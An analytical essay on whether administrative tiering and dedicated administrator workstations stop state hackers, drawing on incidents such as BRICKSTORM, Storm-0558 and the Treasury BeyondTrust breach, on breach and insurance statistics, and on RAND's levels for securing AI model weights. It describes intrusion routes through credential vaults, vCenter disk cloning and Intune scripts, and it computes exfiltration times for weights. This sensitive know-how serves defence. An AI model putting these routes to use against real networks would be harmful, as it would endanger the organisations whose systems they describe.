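After further malicious activity on 19 July, SingHealth's staff could no longer browse the web from their work computers. Investigators detected nothing suspicious after that, but they had already been removing the attacker's footholds for more than a week, so the separation from the internet cannot be the only reason. Singapore's Ministry of Health's *Ministerial Statement on the Committee of Inquiry into the Cyber-Attack* also describes a new system that monitors the patient database and blocks unauthorized queries. Like the database credentials, it should still be useful against someone who controls an administrator's account.

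### Sorting the cases

Each of these organizations had at least some of the controls, but the controls left something important uncovered. The gap was an application in a test tenant, and perhaps a file, at Microsoft, the gateway at MITRE, service accounts at Cloudflare, and an alternative login at SingHealth. No investigator has shown that an operator in any of these cases crossed a fully enforced tier boundary by compromising an administrator who used a dedicated workstation. Storm-0558 may have done so, but investigators may never establish whether it did.

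A more recent intrusion at SonicWall, a firewall maker, is another example of a state operator using an interface meant for programs. SonicWall's *Cloud Backup Security Incident Investigation Complete and Strengthened Cyber Resilience* reports that a state-sponsored operator took backup files from its cloud storage through an API call, a request that one program sends to another. The company says Mandiant's investigation confirmed that the activity was confined to those files. It is unclear what controls protected the API, so the case adds little evidence about tiering.

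Microsoft's account is less credible than Cloudflare's and MITRE's. Microsoft left an explanation uncorrected for months after learning it was wrong, even while a government board was asking about it. Cloudflare and MITRE published embarrassing details soon after their investigations, though both also had reasons to emphasize the defenses that had worked.

In the table, "bypassed" means the operator reached their goal by a route the control did not cover, and "partial" means the organization had not fully applied the control. "Effective" applies only to the systems named.

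| Case | Result | Controls on administrative access | What the operator took | What held | Who describes the controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingHealth | Partial, then bypassed | Second factor for administrators, with other ways to log in | Records of almost 1.5 million patients | Database credentials, for several weeks | Public inquiry |
| Midnight Blizzard | Bypassed | Secure workstations and dedicated accounts for production systems | Corporate email and some source code | Unclear | Self-reported |
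| Storm-0558 | Probably bypassed, but unproven | The same, though perhaps not at the time of the theft | A signing key, then email from 22 organizations | Unclear | Self-reported, with a government review of the intrusion |
| MITRE NERVE | Bypassed at the gateway, effective at the network's edge | Second factor for remote access, otherwise unclear | Credentials and control of virtual machines | Separation from the main business network | Self-reported |
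| Cloudflare | Partial for programs' accounts, effective for the global network | Hardware security keys and narrow access rights | Internal documents and probably 76 code repositories | The global network and customer data | Self-reported, with an outside review of the intrusion |
| SonicWall | Unclear | Unclear | Cloud backup files | Products, source code and customer networks | Self-reported, with an outside investigation |

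## Whether the systems behind the controls can be protected too

The intruders at MITRE took over systems that ran many virtual machines, and CISA's red teams reached administrators' workstations through the software that managed those workstations. Advocates of tiering say an organization can correct such failures by moving the powerful system it left outside Tier 0 into that tier. UgurTGudekli, for example, blames the placement of a password server rather than the product. Perez (2026), in *Hardening Intune*, similarly argues that attackers who misuse Intune, Microsoft's cloud service for managing computers and phones, exploit poor control over who has administrator access.

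Critics answer that each protective tool becomes another system to protect. A tool that changes administrators' passwords or updates their workstations needs control over those accounts or workstations, so an intruder who takes over the tool gains the same control. The tool's vendor also remains outside any security boundary the customer draws.

Under the clean source principle, Tier 0 consists of the domain controllers, every system that directly controls them, every system that directly controls those, and so on until there is nothing left to add. Defenders are right that this rule always determines what belongs in Tier 0, but that may include a supplier's servers, which the customer cannot lock down.

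### Credential vaults

In Microsoft's April 2026 case, an intruder used a misplaced server to take over a domain in under four hours. The server was a credential vault, which stores administrators' passwords and often relays their sessions. The intruder did not need an unknown software flaw. UgurTGudekli identifies the intruder only as a "threat actor", so we can't count the case as evidence about states in particular.

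He describes two ways a vault in Tier 1 can undo tiering. In the first, an intruder with a server administrator's account takes control of the machine that relays sessions, waits for a domain administrator to connect and steals her credentials. The second applies to vaults that automatically change domain administrators' passwords. Such a vault has an account with permission to change them, and the intruder can steal that account's credentials from the server without waiting for anyone to connect.

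Vendors reply that their session servers come hardened, and some avoid handling the administrator's credentials at all. UgurTGudekli accepts that this helps. But if the server belongs to Tier 1, anyone who administers that tier can switch off those protections with ordinary management tools. He recommends putting the core of the vault in Tier 0 and giving each tier its own session server, with the Tier 0 server reachable only from dedicated workstations. A stolen Tier 1 account would no longer control the vault, which blocks both routes.

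Operators with suspected links to China have gone after vaults too. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes an intrusion in which the operators used a server administrator's credentials to log in repeatedly to a machine running a vault called Secret Server. They left traces consistent with a tool that extracts and decrypts every stored password. This weakness also looks correctable, since a server administrator's account should not have had access to that machine.

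Getting rid of the vault might not help, because staff with nowhere better to keep passwords tend to put them in scripts. In another intrusion, the same operators used a password they had read in a script.

### Virtualization hosts

Many domain controllers are virtual machines, and their disks are files on a host. An intruder who controls vCenter, the VMware server that manages such hosts, can copy a domain controller's disk and read the Active Directory database from the copy. Yoder and colleagues found that the operators cloned domain controllers, login servers or vaults in at least two cases. The operators never switched the copies on, so the security software installed on them never ran. In one log, they deleted the copy of a domain controller less than half an hour after making it.

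An intruder who controls vCenter doesn't need to log in to a domain controller, so restricting who may log in doesn't help. Carrera (2026) writes in *vSphere and BRICKSTORM Malware* that such an intruder makes traditional tiering effectively "irrelevant".

BRICKSTORM is a backdoor that Chinese state operators install mainly on VMware systems to keep long-term access. CISA's *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), written with the NSA and Canada's cyber agency, traces one intrusion in detail:

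1. On 11 April 2024 the operators used a hidden control page on a web server at the edge of the network. From there they logged in to a nearby domain controller with a service account and copied its database.
2. The next day they used a second service account to log in to a domain controller on the internal network, and copied that database too.
3. The second database gave them the credentials of an outside IT contractor, which they used to reach vCenter and install BRICKSTORM.

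They also reached two jump servers and an AD FS server, from which they took cryptographic keys. They kept their access until at least 3 September 2025.

In this intrusion, the operators took the domain before they compromised vCenter, the virtualization system they then used to keep their access for almost 17 months. Enforced tiers should have stopped both logins, because a domain controller would have refused Remote Desktop connections from a web server. CISA could not establish how the operators got the second service account, and it is unclear whether the organization had any tiering.

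In the intrusions that Yoder and colleagues investigated, the operators often first compromised a network appliance, such as a remote-access gateway, where their malware probably captured an administrator's password for vCenter. Moving vCenter into Tier 0 therefore has to include restricting how it can be reached. Carrera recommends that administrators manage it only from dedicated workstations and that the network block connections from anywhere else. Operators could then do little with a captured password from the appliance.

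vCenter is an awkward member of Tier 0 even so. Its built-in superuser account does not support modern multi-factor authentication, and standard endpoint security software does not run on it. It has a firewall, but an intruder with the right stolen credentials can switch that off through vCenter's own management interface. Carrera therefore puts much of the protection elsewhere, in network equipment and in encryption that makes a cloned disk unreadable without a key from a separate server. This is sound advice, but it also supports the critics, because the network equipment and the key server now need protecting as well.

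Carrera's attribution of the BRICKSTORM intrusions to weak architecture, rather than flaws in vendors' products, is too broad for the whole campaign. About six weeks before Carrera's account, *From BRICKSTORM to GRIMBOLT* (Ukhanov, Sislo and colleagues, 2026) described a group with suspected Chinese links that installed BRICKSTORM through a flaw in Dell's RecoverPoint for Virtual Machines. The flaw was a fixed administrator password that Dell had left in the product, and the group had been using it since at least mid-2024. A customer who placed the appliance in Tier 0 would have brought that password into the tier. Strict network isolation might still have kept the group from reaching the login page, but investigators could not confirm how the group first got in.

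These systems also weaken the argument that tiering exposes intruders by making them take more steps. The operators that Yoder and colleagues tracked went undetected for 393 days on average, often longer than the victims kept their logs. At one victim, the operators installed a new copy of the backdoor on vCenter after the investigation began and set it to stay silent for months. Google Cloud describes a non-Chinese group, UNC3944, that also attacks VMware systems, partly because security tools have so little visibility there.

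### Remote-support products

BeyondTrust, which sells products for managing privileged access, offers a cloud version of Remote Support, a tool that lets help-desk staff see and control a user's computer. In December 2024 the company told the US Treasury that an intruder had a key to that service. According to the Treasury's letter to senators, quoted in TechTarget's *Treasury Department breached through BeyondTrust service*, the intruder used the key to override the service's security, reach users' workstations and open unclassified documents. The Treasury attributed the intrusion to a Chinese state-sponsored operator.

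The Hacker News' *BeyondTrust Zero-Day Breach* (2025) reports the company's finding that the intruder who reached the Treasury first used a previously unknown flaw in another firm's application to enter one of BeyondTrust's AWS accounts. There the intruder obtained a key that worked on a separate AWS account. The key let the intruder reset passwords in the Remote Support systems of 17 customers. BeyondTrust seems to have left the credential for one system within reach of an intruder on another, which is the mistake tiering is meant to prevent in its customers' networks.

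The Treasury could not have patched that application, replaced the key or watched the AWS account. Tiering inside the department would not have kept the operator off its users' workstations, although it assumes that some workstations will be compromised. OPB's *Treasury says Chinese hackers remotely accessed documents in 'major' cyber incident* (2024) reports that "several" were accessed and that there was no evidence of continued access after the Treasury took the service offline. Perhaps the Treasury's internal boundaries contained the operator, but the operator may also have wanted only those documents or lost access before going further.

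An organization can at least keep such a product off its domain controllers and dedicated workstations, so that a vendor's stolen key does not reach Tier 0. It could also run the support software on its own servers, which would remove its dependence on the vendor's key. WA SOC's *BeyondTrust Discloses Data Breach Details* (2025), a notice from Western Australia's government, relays the company's statement that the breach affected only the cloud version. But BeyondTrust disclosed two flaws in its remote-access products that same month, and a customer who hosts the software still relies on the vendor's code and has to patch such flaws promptly.

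### Cloud services that manage the workstations

Dedicated workstations need updates and security settings, and many organizations use Intune to install them. Intune can also run scripts on the machines it manages, so an intruder who controls it can take over a workstation that has never been used for email or web browsing.

Mandiant's red team did this to a client that, by Mandiant's account, had most elements of full tiering. *(In)tuned to Takeovers* (Van Geluwe de Berlaere, Madden and de Jong, 2024) describes tiers in the client's Active Directory and separate physical workstations for its cloud administrators. These administrators had cloud-only accounts, used multi-factor authentication and switched on their most powerful rights only when needed.

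The team first obtained the right to add credentials to the accounts that programs use in the client's cloud, though Mandiant does not explain how. One of those accounts could change Intune's settings, and the team used it to alter a script that ran on the dedicated workstations at startup. It then waited for an administrator to activate her rights, took over her session and gained the highest level of control over the client's cloud directory.

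This is the most direct published evidence that a well-resourced intruder can get past dedicated workstations, and the workstations' separation from email and the web made no difference. It still fits the defenders' view, because the program's account controlled Tier 0 machines and so belonged in Tier 0, as did the right to add credentials to it. TrustedSec, a security consultancy, finds that such accounts are often left over from an old trial or automation project, and that most organizations do not monitor the changes these accounts make in Intune.

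An organization can limit each Intune administrator to certain devices, so that the help desk manages ordinary laptops and only Tier 0 staff manage dedicated workstations. But *Tier Breakers*, a 2026 talk by Naunheim and Christensen at the TROOPERS security conference, shows that some Intune permissions cannot be limited this way. One covers the enrolment records, which can hold the label that sorts machines into groups. In their example, an administrator responsible for ordinary laptops changes the label on a dedicated workstation. Intune then treats the workstation as an ordinary laptop, so she can run a script on it.

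The organization could close this route by sorting machines differently, or by giving the permission only to Tier 0 staff. It could also require a second administrator to approve every script, as Mandiant recommends. Naunheim and Christensen question whether the approval rule is ready for large organizations. It covers all scripts at once, does not notify the approvers and breaks automated processes.

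The abstract of *Tier Breakers*, a TROOPERS talk, goes further and refers to platform limits that "(currently) no configuration can fully compensate for". These limits may not last, because Microsoft can change its product, and the slides note that support for restricting administrators is improving. To work around them, the speakers suggest a second tenant, which they call a Red Tenant, that holds only the administrators' accounts and workstations. The help desk in the main tenant then has no rights over those machines.

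Their example is a demonstration, not a real intrusion, and Christensen works for SpecterOps, which sells software for finding such routes. But according to eGroup's *How Identity-Based Attacks Bypass Intune Security*, attackers used stolen credentials and administrative access to Intune to wipe devices at a company called Stryker.

Misuse of a management system can also be hard to notice, because the intruder does what administrators do every day. The NolaCon talk *LOLMgmt* describes a test attack through Microsoft's older software-distribution system. The speakers checked the resulting records against 2,886 public detection rules, and no rule flagged the techniques specific to that system.

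### Which failures correct membership would have prevented

| Failure | Intruder | Would correct Tier 0 membership have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Credential vault in Tier 1, Microsoft's 2026 case | Unidentified | Yes |
| Service accounts that could log in to domain controllers from a web server | Chinese state operators | Probably, if the domain enforced its tiers |
| Domain controllers cloned through vCenter | Suspected Chinese operators | Probably, if only dedicated workstations could reach vCenter |
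| Program's account with power over Intune | Mandiant's red team | Yes |
| Intune permissions that cover every device | None known | Only by moving more work to Tier 0 staff, or with a second tenant |
| Fixed password in Dell's appliance | Suspected Chinese operators | No, though isolating the appliance might have |
| Stolen BeyondTrust key | Chinese state operator | No, though it could keep the key from reaching Tier 0 |

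Defenders of tiering are right about most of these failures, including several that involved state operators. But they are classifying systems in hindsight, when any system that gave an intruder control of the domain belonged in Tier 0 by definition. An organization benefits only if it finds the system before the intruder does, and the organizations that CISA tested mostly had not. The fact that such failures can be corrected in principle is therefore a weak defence of tiering as organizations practise it.

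The critics' case is strongest in the last two rows, for different reasons. Dell's customers could have isolated the appliance without knowing it was faulty. Isolation helps much less when a vendor's cloud service has to reach the customer's machines to do its job. A Red Tenant has this problem too, since Microsoft runs both tenants, and Storm-0558 showed that a state can obtain one of Microsoft's keys.

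### Fewer dependencies, and what they cost

Defenders of tiering can accept all this and still argue that an organization should reduce the number of systems it has to trust. Suppose Tier 0 depends on k products, and a state has an independent probability q of compromising each one in a given year. The chance that it compromises at least one is 1 − (1 − q)^k. With an invented q of 2%, that chance is about 33% for 20 products and 10% for five. Real products differ greatly in how well their makers protect them, so dropping 15 minor tools does little if the remaining five include the one the state can already break into.

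Some reductions look straightforward, such as removing remote-support software from Tier 0 machines and running domain controllers on a few dedicated hosts that the administrators of the organization's other virtual machines cannot control. Simpler systems are also easier to check, which partly addresses the complaint that organizations do not know what belongs in Tier 0.

The burden is mostly staff time. Tier 0 administrators, of whom there should be few, have to patch and monitor the separate session servers, the separate key server and the second tenant. Carrera would also take the right to clone virtual machines away from ordinary administrators and reserve it for an emergency account. This prevents them from copying a domain controller, but it also hinders anyone who clones machines as part of routine work. When an administrator's dedicated workstation breaks, nobody can fix it remotely.

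Cutting a dedicated workstation's dependencies can reduce security as well as convenience. Naunheim and Christensen include Microsoft's security software among the indirect routes to the workstation, because it lets analysts open a remote session on the machine. Removing the software closes that route but gives defenders less information if an intruder gets in another way. Defenders can keep some of that information by having the workstation send its logs to a central store, which can receive them without having any control over the workstation.

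## What breach statistics show about criminals and states

An investigation of one intrusion can show how a state got around a control, but not how many other intruders the control stopped. Breach statistics might provide that information because they cover many victims. If tiering and dedicated workstations mainly hinder commodity attacks, organizations that have them should suffer fewer criminal breaches than similar organizations without them, but about as many breaches by states.

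### Where the 98% figure comes from

Microsoft's annual Digital Defense Report (2022) charts the safeguards that customers lacked when the company's staff helped them recover from attacks. Of these customers, 98% had no tiering in Active Directory, and none used dedicated workstations. A Microsoft consultant, writing on the blog of the software company Quest, cites the 98% figure for readers who wonder whether tiering is worth the effort.

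The chart apparently covers more than ransomware, since Microsoft describes its ransomware recoveries in another chapter, with different numbers. Powerful accounts lacked a second factor in 88% of the ransomware cases, compared with 70% of the customers in the chart. None of the ransomware victims had properly separated their administrators' credentials with dedicated workstations. Microsoft does not say how much the two groups overlap, or how many of the customers in the chart had been attacked by a state.

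It gives no sample size for the chart either. All 24 percentages in the chart are even numbers, which would be unlikely unless there were about 50 customers. If there were 50, the 98% without tiering were 49 customers, and any estimate of what tiering achieves depends on the one customer that had it and still needed Microsoft's help.

These customers had also suffered attacks so severe that they called in a recovery team. A tiered organization that found an intruder on three laptops and reinstalled them would probably not have called Microsoft. The figure therefore covers severe breaches, which tiering is supposed to prevent, and is of little use for estimating how often intruders get in.

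### The missing comparison

The chart has no comparison group, so it does not show how many similar organizations had tiering and escaped a severe breach. Suppose there are 10,000 comparable organizations, 100 of them suffer a breach, and two of those 100 have tiering. The effect of tiering then depends on how many of the 10,000 have it:

| Share of all organizations with tiering | Breaches among those with tiering | Breaches among those without | Odds of a breach with tiering |
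|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 of 100 | 98 of 9,900 | About twice as high |
| 2% | 2 of 200 | 98 of 9,800 | The same |
| 5% | 2 of 500 | 98 of 9,500 | 61% lower |
| 10% | 2 of 1,000 | 98 of 9,000 | 82% lower |
| 20% | 2 of 2,000 | 98 of 8,000 | 92% lower |

The 98% figure is compatible with tiering that does nothing if 2% of organizations had full tiering in 2022, and with tiering that prevents most severe breaches if 10% did. Full tiering takes a lot of work and was probably rare then, but interpreting the figure requires knowing how rare.

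The small sample adds to the uncertainty. If 5% of comparable organizations had tiering and it had no effect, a random group of 50 victims would still include at most one organization with tiering about 28% of the time. If 10% had it, this would happen only about 3% of the time. Chance could also explain why none of the victims had dedicated workstations. If 5% of organizations used them to no effect, a group of 50 victims would include none of those organizations about 8% of the time.

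Microsoft's report includes something like a base rate for one other safeguard, multi-factor authentication. By May 2022, about 33% of administrators in Microsoft's cloud directory used it, and 30% of the customers in the chart required it for privileged accounts. The same calculation gives odds only 13% lower for organizations with the safeguard. Because the comparison mixes administrators with organizations, the 13% should not be taken as an estimate. But Microsoft (2025) says that multi-factor authentication blocks over 99% of unauthorized access attempts, an effect that is not apparent from the chart.

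Finding a base rate for tiering would also require a consistent definition. Microsoft's responders presumably examined each network closely before deciding whether it had tiering, and may have counted a half-finished version as none. In a survey, many companies that only give administrators a second account will say they have tiering. If 2% of organizations have tiering by the responders' standard but 10% claim it in a survey, comparing the responders' figure for breached organizations with the survey's base rate would make a useless control appear to cut the odds of a breach by 82%.

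### What else tiered organizations do

Even with a reliable base rate, confounding would remain a problem, because organizations that adopt a control may also differ in other ways that affect their risk. An organization that can keep administrator accounts separate for years probably also installs patches on time and has someone reading its logs.

Suppose tiering has no effect. Of 100,000 organizations, 10,000 are well run and have a 0.2% chance of a severe breach each year, while the other 90,000 have a 1% chance. Tiering is in place at 4,000 of the well-run organizations and 1,000 of the others.

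- The 5,000 organizations with tiering suffer 18 breaches, a rate of 0.36%.
- The 95,000 without it suffer 902 breaches, a rate of 0.95%.

Organizations with tiering appear 62% safer, although tiering did nothing to protect them. About 2% of the breached organizations have tiering, as in Microsoft's chart. Comparing well-run organizations only with each other would show no effect, but an analyst would need to know which ones were well run.

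Microsoft's customers had many weaknesses besides a lack of tiering. In the same chart, 98% still allowed outdated login protocols, 90% had an insecure Active Directory configuration and 76% lacked proper patch management. A vendor selling a fix for any of these problems could cite the chart just as advocates of tiering do.

Confounding can also make a control look worse than it is, and this is more likely when the attackers are states. Defense contractors and cloud providers have more reason than most companies to adopt tiering because foreign governments want what they hold. They may therefore suffer more state intrusions than a furniture retailer with no tiering, and a simple comparison would make tiering appear to increase intrusions.

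### Insurance claims

Insurance data at least include companies that did not suffer a breach. Marsh McLennan (2023), a professional services firm that brokers insurance, compared companies' security questionnaires with US cyber insurance claims. The claims run from November 2020 to November 2021 and include reported incidents that led to no insured loss.

For each control, Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* divides the probability of an incident among companies without the control by the probability among companies with it. A ratio of 2 means that companies without the control were twice as likely to report an incident.

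| Control | Ratio | Companies that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic enforcement of security settings | 5.58 | 96% |
| Software that manages administrator rights on desktops | 2.92 | 35% |
| Advanced security software on devices | 2.23 | 82% |
| Second factor for remote logins | 1.25 | Not given |
| Second factor for administrators' access | 0.85 | Not given |
| Second factor for remote logins, administrators and critical data together | 1.44 | Not given |

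The ten controls with the highest ratios do not include tiering or dedicated workstations. The most similar control among them is software that manages administrator rights on desktops. Companies that had it were about 66% less likely to report an incident. This software makes it harder for an intruder to gain administrator rights on an employee's laptop and steal credentials from it. Unlike tiering, it does not stop a domain administrator from logging in to a file server, so the 66% is not an estimate of tiering's effect.

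It may not be a good estimate for the desktop software either. Marsh McLennan considered each control separately, without adjusting for a company's other controls, and warns that companies tend to adopt controls together, so the ratios can't be multiplied.

Taken literally, the ratio for administrators' second factor means that companies requiring one were about 18% more likely to report an incident. Marsh McLennan reads a ratio below 1 as no discernible effect, and a second factor is very unlikely to cause breaches. Perhaps larger companies, which have more incidents to report, were more likely to require one. Some companies may also have introduced the requirement after an incident but before filling in the questionnaire. If effects like these can make a useful control look slightly harmful, they could also make the desktop software look much better than it is.

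The highest ratio, for enforcing security settings automatically, has a different weakness, because only 4% of companies lacked this control and that small group probably neglected its security. Companies also reported on their own controls, and they had a reason to overstate them because insurers were then refusing cover to companies with poor controls.

*New report*, from the identity software vendor Okta, promotes another Marsh McLennan analysis, which estimates that identity security could save billions. The estimate covers a whole package of measures, of which privileged access is only one, so it can't show how much of the savings would come from tiering.

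Insurance claims are a particularly poor guide to espionage, because a company that doesn't know a foreign government has stolen its designs files no claim. A study based on claims would count that company among those that had no incident. Claims capture ransomware better, since the victim knows about the attack within hours and has losses to claim.

### Newer figures from Microsoft

Microsoft's later figures mostly measure other things. For its 2023 report, Microsoft ranked safeguards that its customers lacked by "return on mitigation", which compares a safeguard's value with the effort of introducing it. It found that simpler measures generally give a higher return. This ranking is useful to a company with a small budget, but a control that ranks low because it is laborious can still be the one that keeps state operators out.

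Microsoft's (2026) summary of the latest edition lists tiered administration among the best safeguards against cyberattacks but doesn't quantify its effect. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) quotes the company's view that the core failure remains "too much standing access, too loosely enforced", which red teams have exploited for years. This is an informed judgment, but it includes no comparison between organizations that have fixed the problem and those that haven't.

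Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026) reports that in 52.2% of the intrusions that began with a valid account, the intruders collected more credentials once inside. This figure relates more directly to tiering, which is meant to limit such theft, and the theft was still common in the year to June 2026. Judging whether tiering limited it would require knowing how far those intruders got with the credentials and which of their victims had tiers.

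### States in the totals

Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) reports that at least 52% of incidents with a known motive involved extortion or ransomware, while 4% involved espionage alone. Virtualization Review's *Refining Your Cybersecurity Strategy Based on Data* (2025) points out that only large organizations can afford Microsoft's incident responders, and that the share of espionage would be much higher among defense contractors and close to zero in retail.

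Motive is also an unreliable guide to who the intruder was. North Korea stole from Bybit for money, and Volt Typhoon seems to have been preparing for sabotage, so neither would count as pure espionage. Microsoft lists data theft separately, at 37%, and some of those thieves may have worked for governments. The percentages exclude intrusions with an unknown motive, and a careful state operator is likely to leave his motive unclear.

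If states do account for about 4% of breaches, overall totals are almost useless for judging whether tiering stops them. Suppose that without tiering there would be 100 breaches, 96 by criminals and four by states, and that tiering prevents 80% of the criminal ones, leaving about 19. The total then falls by 81% if tiering also stops every state operator, and by 77% if it stops none of them. No survey of this kind could reliably detect so small a difference.

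Testing the claim properly would require a dataset that records both the type of attacker and the victim's controls. Microsoft's breakdown by motive omits the controls, while its chart of missing controls and Marsh McLennan's ratios do not separate attackers by type.

The evidence that tiering hinders criminals is stronger than the evidence that it hinders them more than states. In 2022 Microsoft wrote that a ransomware attack on an entire organization relies on a highly privileged account. Its experts studied more than 100 incidents and found that three-quarters of the attackers used such an account to spread their software. Tiering makes these accounts harder to steal. But Microsoft also observed that ransomware gangs had adopted methods of stealing credentials and moving through networks that used to be typical of targeted attacks. Volt Typhoon relied on similar methods, so blocking them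 should hinder both kinds of intruder, at least at first.

There is also some indirect evidence that criminals move on to easier victims. Microsoft received fewer reports of ransomware from North America and Europe that year and more from Latin America, and thought criminals might have been looking for softer targets. It attributed the decline mainly to law enforcement and geopolitical events, since it had seen no great improvement in network security. If tiering also diverts criminals to organizations without it, comparing the two groups will overstate how many breaches tiering prevents overall.

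Criminals may also become more persistent. Help Net Security describes a test in which AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI took over an entire simulated domain in 32 steps, with no one defending it. If software can keep trying other routes with little effort, fewer criminals will need to give up when the first is closed, and statistics from 2022 will be a poor guide to their behavior.

### Why state intrusions are harder to count

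If an operator steals a technician's password, finds that it opens no servers and gives up, the only trace may be an infected laptop. The help desk reinstalls it and records a routine malware infection. Even if the security team recognizes a state's tools, it has little reason to publish a failed attempt. Cloudflare's account of a partly failed intrusion is a rare exception. Breach statistics are therefore especially likely to omit cases where tiering worked.

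Breach statistics also omit undetected intrusions, and tiering may affect how many there are. Suppose that states break into 100 organizations without tiering, which discover 20% of the intrusions. Among 100 similar organizations with tiering, states succeed only 50 times, and the organizations discover 60% of the intrusions because abnormal logins are easier to spot. The public would know of 20 intrusions without tiering and 30 with it, so tiering would look harmful even though it halved the number of intrusions and tripled the chance of discovering each one.

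Even when a state intrusion becomes public, the victim's controls usually remain private. Companies have reason not to disclose whether they used tiering, since admitting they had none invites lawsuits and further attacks, and saying they had it means explaining why it failed. Government advisories, including the one on Volt Typhoon, leave out such details to protect victims, so even a complete list of the group's known victims would not show how tiered organizations had fared.

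## What the evidence implies for protecting model weights

Companies that train frontier AI models have to decide how far to rely on tiering and dedicated workstations to protect their weights from foreign governments. They can start with RAND's 2024 report, for which Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, listed 38 ways to steal weights and estimated which attackers could manage each one. The report's security levels are based on expert judgment, not on tests of companies that had reached them.

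### RAND's levels and what they ask of administrators

Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should thwart | Examples of what it asks |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | A second factor for sensitive accounts, and no more rights than each role needs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Hardware security keys, and weights only on servers |
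| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Two people to approve sensitive code, and interfaces that make weights hard to copy |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Locked-down devices, hardware limits on outgoing data, and computation that keeps weights encrypted outside a protected part of the chip |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, and no one working alone |

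None of RAND's five levels mentions dedicated workstations for administrators or administrative tiering. SL3 includes "dedicated devices", but these are the machines that store weights or encryption keys, which must not also run less secure applications. SL4 comes closer, because anyone with sensitive access must use a device that has far fewer functions than a normal computer, such as a Chromebook, and runs only approved applications. An administrator who used this device only for sensitive access would have a dedicated workstation, but RAND does not require that.

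The omission may mean little, because RAND also tells companies to follow broader US government security standards at SL3 and SL4, and it says its lists are a guide for security teams, not a complete standard. Still, a company can't cite RAND's report as evidence that dedicated workstations protect weights from states.

RAND focuses more on who can read the weights. For SL3, it suggests letting at most 20 people copy them, 50 work with them directly on an isolated network, and 100 run their own code on them through an interface that limits what comes out. The experts disagreed sharply about such numbers. Some thought weights could be secure only if a few dozen people at most had access, while others thought so deep a cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

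Many of the people with access to model weights are researchers. Nevo and colleagues point out that popular software for debugging models and studying their internals gives its users the full weights. A company could therefore put every administrator on a dedicated workstation and still lose its weights through a researcher's laptop. Under the clean source principle, that laptop needs as much protection as the weights.

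The experts also worried about emergency access, which may let someone in operations or the legal department reach every relevant encryption key. An attacker who stole one of these sessions could bypass most other defences, so the people with this access especially need dedicated workstations. SL5 removes emergency access, so if a key is lost, the company loses whatever that key protected.

### How stealing weights differs from ordinary espionage

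Discovering an intrusion late is less useful when the target is model weights than when it is email. A government that reads a ministry's email usually wants future email too, so the ministry can still protect whatever its staff have yet to write. A government that steals weights needs only one complete copy, which it can then run without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. Microsoft could block the signing key that Storm-0558 had stolen, but nothing a developer does after the theft will get the copied weights back.

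A partial defence is worth less for protecting model weights than for stopping ordinary espionage, because a company can lose its weights only once and so should care more about whether any operation succeeds than about how many do. As an invented example, suppose ten state operations a year target a company, each with a 30% chance of success, and tiering cuts that chance to 5%. If the operations are independent, the expected number of successes falls from three a year to one every two years, which is a large improvement against ordinary espionage. But the chance that at least one operation succeeds in a year falls only from 97% to 40%, and over three years it is still 79%.

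Weights are also easier to guard than most secrets. A password or a signing key fits in a short message, whereas RAND estimated in 2024 that the largest models took up terabytes. Most people who use a model need only its answers. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture but not its weights, which is one reason Nevo and colleagues concentrated on weights.

A later RAND report covers algorithmic insights, the research ideas that make training more efficient. A company can keep its weights on a few secured servers, but ideas can leak through channels that carry very little data. Limits on outgoing data therefore do almost nothing to protect research ideas, and the security of employees' ordinary accounts and laptops matters more.

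### How much carries over from Windows networks

Most of the evidence about tiering comes from Windows domains, but model weights are usually stored on Linux clusters, often in a cloud provider's data center. A domain controller can refuse a login from an unapproved machine, while on a Linux cluster the company has to build that restriction itself from rules for login keys, cloud accounts and network connections. A success rate measured in one environment may therefore not hold in the other.

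Attackers can use stolen credentials just as well on Linux and in the cloud, as one of CISA's tests and the Bybit theft showed. Nevo and colleagues also describe the breach of LastPass, which stores customers' passwords. The intruder exploited a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, for which a patch had been available for more than two years, to record what the employee typed. The intruder then used the captured password to reach sensitive company material. A dedicated workstation would not have had media software, so the breach is close to an ideal example of what this control can prevent, although Nevo and colleagues do not say whether the intruder worked for a state.

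The clean source principle applies fully to model weights, because it does not depend on any operating system. On a training cluster, though, it covers more software than administrators may expect. Every training job reads and writes the weights, so an intruder who gets code into a job can reach them without an administrator's account, even if the administrators' machines are protected. RAND thinks popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict security review because they depend on so much other software.

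### When delay saves the weights

Tiering can delay an intruder's access to the weights, and a limit on outgoing data slows him down while he copies them. The copying time is the size of the file divided by the rate at which data can leave.

The table covers a model of one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes). It also shows 100 gigabytes, because RAND advises companies to assume that a thief needs at most a tenth of the full size. The thief might store each number less precisely or take only part of the model.

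| Rate at which data can leave | Time to copy 1,000 GB | Time to copy 100 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 50 GB per year | 20 years | 2 years |
| 400 kilobytes per hour | 285 years | 29 years |

The first two rates are ordinary network speeds. The third is RAND's example for SL4, where no more than 5% of the model's size may leave in a year, and the fourth is its example of a limited interface for researchers at SL3.

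Whether an alarm helps depends on these times. Cloudflare's team disabled the intruder's main account 35 minutes after its alert. At 10 gigabits per second, a thief who started copying when the alert fired would have finished long before then. At 100 megabits per second, he would have copied about 26 gigabytes, or 3% of the larger file and a quarter of the smaller one. The last sign of the intruder at Cloudflare came almost 19 hours after the alert, and at the slower speed a thief could have copied 855 gigabytes by then.

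A strict enough limit on outbound data works even without an alarm. The Chinese operators who used BRICKSTORM went unnoticed for 393 days on average. Over that period, a limit of 50 gigabytes a year would let out about 54 gigabytes, or 5% of the larger file. It would also let out over half of the smaller one, so the limit is safe only if the company has not overestimated how much a thief needs. A very slow theft may also be worth less, since the company will probably have trained a better model by then.

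The delay that tiering causes has no such guarantee, because an operator who reaches the weights unnoticed can then copy them at full speed.

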